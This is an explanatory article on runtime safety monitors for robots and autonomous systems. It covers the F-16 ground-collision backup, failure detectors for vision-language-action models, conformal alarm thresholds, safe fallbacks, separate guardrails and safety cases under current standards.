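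Many monitors would not check that far ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing work focuses on local safety, such as avoiding a collision or staying on the road, and proposes checking whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after following a command. A monitor that checked only for nearby obstacles would let the robot enter the corridor.

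### A backup for fighter pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

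In this case, the unproved controller is a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the ground.

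The system must not take over too early either, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came no more than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

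The developers required the collision-avoidance system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed. Ranking collision prevention last helped persuade pilots to accept the system.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and the 98% is an estimate of its capability, not a measured result. Still, the saves are good evidence that a simple backup can protect people from a controller that nobody can verify.

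Fighter jets are an unusually favourable case, with advantages that a robot in a kitchen lacks. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the same manoeuvre, pulling up, nearly always works and rarely endangers anyone else.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can calculate a braking distance, but it has no formula for predicting whether a robot is about to drop a cup or misunderstand an instruction. Researchers have therefore built detectors that check the policy for signs of failure.

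*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two such signs. One is unfamiliar activity inside the network. Its detector measures how far this activity is from its training average, relative to how much it normally varies. If a value averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The detector does this for many values at once and accounts for correlations between them.

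The other sign that a robot is probably in trouble is repeated disagreement between its successive plans. Many VLA models plan a sequence of movements, carry out only the first few and then plan again, so the new plan can be compared with the rest of the old one where they overlap.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the combined detector on six physical tasks with two VLA models, using about 80 episodes for each combination of task and model. They measured its precision (the share of alarms that are correct), averaged over different levels of recall (the share of failures caught). A perfect detector would score 1. With X-VLA, the detector scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on five tasks and 0.86 on the sixth. With π0.5, it scored between 0.63 and 0.96. Random alarms would score roughly the share of episodes that fail, so part of the variation may reflect how often each model failed.

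Unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure, and a policy can fail without either warning sign. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on the detector alone around people. The arm that fetched soup when told to fetch tomato sauce may have been such a case, since it made a familiar movement towards a familiar object.

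### Setting the alarm

A detector produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can choose this threshold with conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution.

Suppose the developers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the other 99. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

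Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs. With only ten, even a threshold set at the highest calibration score allows a rate of 1 in 11, about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for small samples and therefore calls its error level approximate.

*SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector for VLA models, uses a version of this method with a threshold that changes during the run. The guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector that assigned scores at random could meet the same 5% limit while missing 95% of failures.

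The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run would be equally likely in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot moves to a dimly lit building, where every successful run scores 0.1 higher. If 20 of the 99 calibration runs scored between 0.52 and 0.62, and four scored higher still, the false-alarm rate rises to about 24%. A shift that lowered the scores of failing runs would be more dangerous, because the monitor would miss more failures without any sign of it.

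A monitor meant to detect unfamiliar situations may work properly only in familiar ones. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, sets its threshold from successful runs of tasks seen in training.

### How well do alarms work on new tasks?

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TuG, a small network that detects failures from a VLA model's internal activity. They trained it on the part of each failed episode before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than the aftermath.

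The table gives the percentage of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging episodes at random from the start would score 20%. The *SAFE* figures are for one version of that detector.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
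| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Physical robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Both detectors do much worse on new tasks, and on the physical robot they are only slightly better than chance. This is a serious weakness because a robot most needs a monitor on new tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also looked for thresholds that would both limit false alarms and guarantee a minimum rate of early detection. Their method found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, depending on the target. When it found one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the experiments where it found a threshold, and the detection limit in 57–90%. An older method always produced a threshold, but met its false-alarm limit in at most 21% of experiments on new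 tasks. A method that sometimes finds no threshold is more useful for certification, because developers learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

Even a working monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose it catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If the robot fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, the monitor raises 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. People who have to respond to all 105 may soon stop taking them seriously, as the F-16 pilot feared.

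These detectors also predict task failure, not harm, so if a robot touches someone during a successful training episode, the detector may learn to treat the contact as normal. An alarm that comes before the failure may still come too late for a safe recovery. Engineers can use these detectors to call for help or slow the robot down, but they still need the physical check on whether the robot can recover.

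### When stopping is dangerous

The usual fallback for an industrial arm is to cut the power and apply the brakes. A humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, possibly onto someone. It needs a fallback that keeps it balanced while it steps back, kneels or sits down, which requires working motors and sensors. Cruise's robotaxi had a different problem, because its fallback was to pull over, which was dangerous with a person under the car.

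*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A monitor with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot, leaving it holding the pan within the child's reach. Kim and colleagues would instead have the monitor increase the distance that the motion controller keeps from the child, such as from 0.3 metres for avoiding a collision to 1 metre for a hot object. The robot could then slow down and put the pan down further from the child.

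A backup controller that has the robot put its pan down further from a child works if there is a free surface there. If the child is between the robot and every free surface, the robot has to either keep holding the pan or pass too close to the child. The backup therefore needs the same ranking of constraints as any other controller, and testers have to stage conflicts that begin after it has taken over.

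### Should safety be inside the model or outside it?

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues argued for separate guardrails. One gate would check plans before the robot starts, and another would check movements before they reach the motors. The robot must have no way to bypass either gate, and the guardrails should not share parameters or training objectives with the model they check.

The alternative is to train the model itself to behave safely, using human feedback or written principles. A model trained this way can learn that handing over a knife is dangerous in some situations and helpful in others, which a filter that measures distances cannot learn. It should also propose fewer unsafe actions, so the guardrails would interrupt it less often.

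Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but they object that if the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. Training data also contain few catastrophic failures to learn from. They argue from examples rather than experiments, but the objection is hard to answer for any hazard that a simple physical check can catch, such as moving too fast near a person.

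The argument is weaker for hazards that require understanding. To recognise that a plan is inappropriate, the outside guardrail may need its own language model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this model may share training data with the one it checks. If each model misses 1 hazard in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if the guardrail misses half the hazards that the first model misses, both miss 1 in 200.

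Shared sensors cause the same problem. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the policy won't see a person whom the camera misses. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false signal sent to a laser scanner can hide an obstacle, and calls for hardware safeguards as well as software checks. For example, a bumper that cuts power to the wheels on contact needs no camera, though a humanoid would need to respond differently.

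Developers should use both training and checks outside the learned part. Training can reduce the number of conflicts and improve the robot's judgement in cases that no rule covers. The outside checks can then enforce the few limits that engineers know how to measure.

### Building a safety case

A safety case has to connect all this evidence to a claim. For the corridor robot, the claim might be that in one named hospital it will stop before hitting anyone, and that if it can't keep every required distance, it will protect people before property. The table shows how the robot's developers might break this claim down.

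| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup can stop the robot within 0.25 metres | Braking calculation and brake tests | A longer stop on a wet floor or with a heavy load |
| The sensors detect everyone within 2 metres | Tests with people of different sizes, clothes and postures | A missed child or wheelchair user |
| The monitor switches in time | Tests with faults planted in the policy | A late switch when the computer is busy |
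| The robot puts people first in a conflict | Staged conflicts with a dummy | A run in which it protects the shelf instead |
| The hospital matches the assumptions | Records from daily operation | Visitors who walk faster than the model allows |

Safety engineers call a possible rebuttal a defeater. Looking for defeaters matters because the people who write a safety case usually want the robot approved and can easily collect evidence in favour. An independent reviewer can ask the developers what observation would make them withdraw each part of the case. If they can't name one, the reviewer learns very little from that part.

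The limits on testing still apply to every part that relies on tests. To show that the sensors miss at most 1 person in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. But they can collect these without running the policy, and the results usually remain valid after the policy is retrained, as the evidence behind a formal proof does, as long as the sensors and their software stay the same.

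The table does not include success rates from benchmarks like LIBERO. Such a rate could support a claim that the robot is useful, or that the backup will rarely have to take over, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the brakes, sensors and switch work.

The safety case also has to change as the robot and its surroundings do. Zheng and colleagues argue that reliability should be a continuing process, not the result of one certification. They want developers to document operating assumptions, fallback behaviour and known limitations, and to feed problems found in service back into tests and proofs.

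### What standards and laws ask for

Standards for autonomous systems require more than good test scores. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case and sets no test score that can replace it. ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles cause when nothing has broken, for example because glare interferes with a sensor. Developers who follow it must search for unknown dangerous situations and justify the risk that remains.

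The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025 to incorporate requirements for robots that work alongside people. Feng and colleagues describe its tradition as preventing harm from hardware failures and software faults. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, lists how much force and pressure different parts of the human body can tolerate. An engineer can check these limits with a force sensor, whatever policy the robot runs, but they do not cover other kinds of harm, such as a robot handing someone the wrong medicine.

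Rules for humanoids are further behind, and ISO has not finished its standard for robots that have to balance actively. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready.

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components that change their own behaviour and perform a safety function. A monitor that keeps learning in service could therefore face a stricter procedure than a fixed one. The EU's AI Act will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply yet.

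The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles combine track and road tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety documents and an audit of how it manages safety. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the national regulator doesn't approve the driving software before sale. It relies heavily on crash reports, investigations and recalls, as in the Waymo cases. A benchmark score alone doesn't count as proof of safety under any of these standards or laws, but under the American system a fault may be discovered only after the cars are on the road.
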